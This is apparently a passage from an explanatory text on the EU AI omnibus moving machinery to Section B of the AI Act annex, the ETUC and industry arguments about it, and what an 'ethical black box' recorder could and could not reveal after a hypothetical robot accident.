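The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, lists product laws in two sections of an annex. High-risk AI in products under Section A must meet both the Act's requirements and the rules for the product. For Section B, only a few of the Act's articles apply directly, and the product law has to supply the detailed requirements.

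The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI omnibus, moved machinery from Section A to Section B on 27 July 2026. The European Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it writes and Parliament or the Council can block. The new rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, training data, logs, human oversight, quality management and the reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028 and give protection consistent with the AI Act. Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

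Industry argues that manufacturers would otherwise have had to prove the same things twice. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a press release from a digital industry trade association, welcomed the end of double conformity assessment and estimated that a typical small or medium-sized company would save up to €600,000 in the first year. The estimate is based on a report by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute. It is a maximum, so a typical company's actual savings could be lower.

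In an article for Social Europe, ETUC representatives argue that the change creates an avoidable risk for workers. They say the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication, as confirmed by the omnibus's own introduction, which lists provisions that let companies include AI risks in their existing risk and quality management. They also point out that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't create a protection that the law leaves out.

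The ETUC's case is weaker where it claims that the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations. The claim is fair for training-data quality and bias, which the control-system rules don't mention, but those rules do cover self-evolving behaviour and the recording of decisions. In an earlier paper, the ETUC had praised the Regulation for expressly addressing AI.

The AI Act's high-risk duties for machinery were originally due to apply in August 2027, so the two-year limbo that the article describes, lasting until August 2028, includes a year in which they would not have applied anyway. The omnibus postponed the duties to August 2028 even for products that stayed in Section A. Workers therefore lose a year of protection because of the postponement, and the move to Section B leaves them worse off than that only if the delegated acts are late or weaker than the AI Act.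 EUROGIP similarly concludes that the effect will depend on what those acts contain.

The ETUC also worries that lawmakers could narrow the definition of a safety component until it excludes AI-supported braking. The present definition covers such braking because the brake is meant to prevent injuries. Machine C is harder to classify if one network both chooses its route and avoids people. The omnibus's introduction excludes AI that serves only automation or efficiency, but the definition itself includes any component whose failure endangers people. The definition is the better guide for an analyst, since a failure can injure a worker whatever the manufacturer intended the network to do.

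### What to record

In 2017, Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed fitting every robot with an "ethical black box". Like an aircraft's flight data recorder, it would continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the robot's internal state, so that investigators could find out how an accident happened.

The table applies the idea to the accident with machine C.

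| Record | Entry for the accident | What investigators could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Software, network and settings | Threshold of 0.01, which the integrator had raised from 0.001 | Who had changed the robot's behaviour |
| Sensor data | Images from 10 seconds before the collision to 5 seconds after | Whether the camera had a clear view of her |
| Interpretation | "Person" 0.004, "box" 0.97 | Whether the network detected her |
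| Options and selection | Carry on, slow or stop; selected "carry on" because 0.004 was below the threshold | Which rule the controller applied |
| Commands and movement | No braking command before contact | Whether the brakes were at fault |
| Human input | No alert on the operator's screen, and no press of the stop button | What the operator could have done |
| Faults and missing data | None | Whether an empty entry means that nothing happened |

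All log entries need timestamps from the same clock. If the operator's console clock runs three seconds behind the robot's and she presses stop just after a collision, the records will look as if she pressed it in time and the robot ignored it.

Storing everything is expensive. If machine C saves ten images a second at 200 kilobytes each, it produces 2 megabytes a second. Over 300 working days of 16 hours each, that comes to about 35 terabytes per robot. Keeping only the 30 seconds around each of 100 stops a day would reduce this to about 1.8 terabytes.

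A recorder that saves images only when the robot stops will leave out the most important near misses. If the robot fails to detect a worker and passes a few centimetres behind her, it doesn't stop, so the recorder saves nothing. The company could also save random samples and give workers a button that saves the last minute of images.

The images will show people at work all day. A company could encrypt them, require both a manager and a workers' representative to unlock them, and delete them after a year unless somebody has reported an accident. An outside body could hold a copy so that the company doesn't control the evidence about its own conduct.

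### What a record can't show about a learned controller

The ETUC's article describes a hypothetical forklift driver whose automatic brake fails to detect a colleague. Nobody can tell the driver whether the fault lay in the sensors, the training data or the AI system. With a record like the one above, investigators could check the sensors quite well by seeing whether the colleague was visible in the images. They would learn much less about the training data or the AI system.

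A score of 0.004 shows that machine C's network didn't register the worker as a likely person, but not why. The tall box is the most obvious possible cause, and engineers could test this by running the saved images through the same network with the box edited out. If the score rose to 0.9, the box probably caused the low score in that scene, though the editing might have changed something else that the network responds to. To make this test possible, the company would have to keep the network file itself, not just its version number. If a controller starts each movement from random noise, as π0.5 does, the company would have to save the noise as well.

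Even a successful rerun wouldn't show whether the training data caused the low score. Engineers might find few images of people behind tall boxes in the data and reasonably suspect that this shortage was the cause. To check, they would have to retrain the network with more of these images, and even a higher score wouldn't prove that the shortage caused the original one.

If a single network turns images directly into movements, the rows for interpretation and selection may be empty. The record would show what the camera captured and what the robot did, but no score or list of rejected options. Having the network generate an explanation wouldn't reliably supply the missing information, because the explanation may not match how the network selected the movement.

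The robot's record also can't show what people knew. In the accident with machine C, it shows the new threshold, but the reports of near misses, the employer's request for fewer stops and the integrator's reasons for agreeing would be in emails and minutes, if anyone wrote them down. The company should keep a second record for decisions by people. For each change to a safety setting, it would need to include a name, a date, the reason, the test results and any objections. It would take up almost no storage and would be more useful than the images for most of the questions in the table of five parties.
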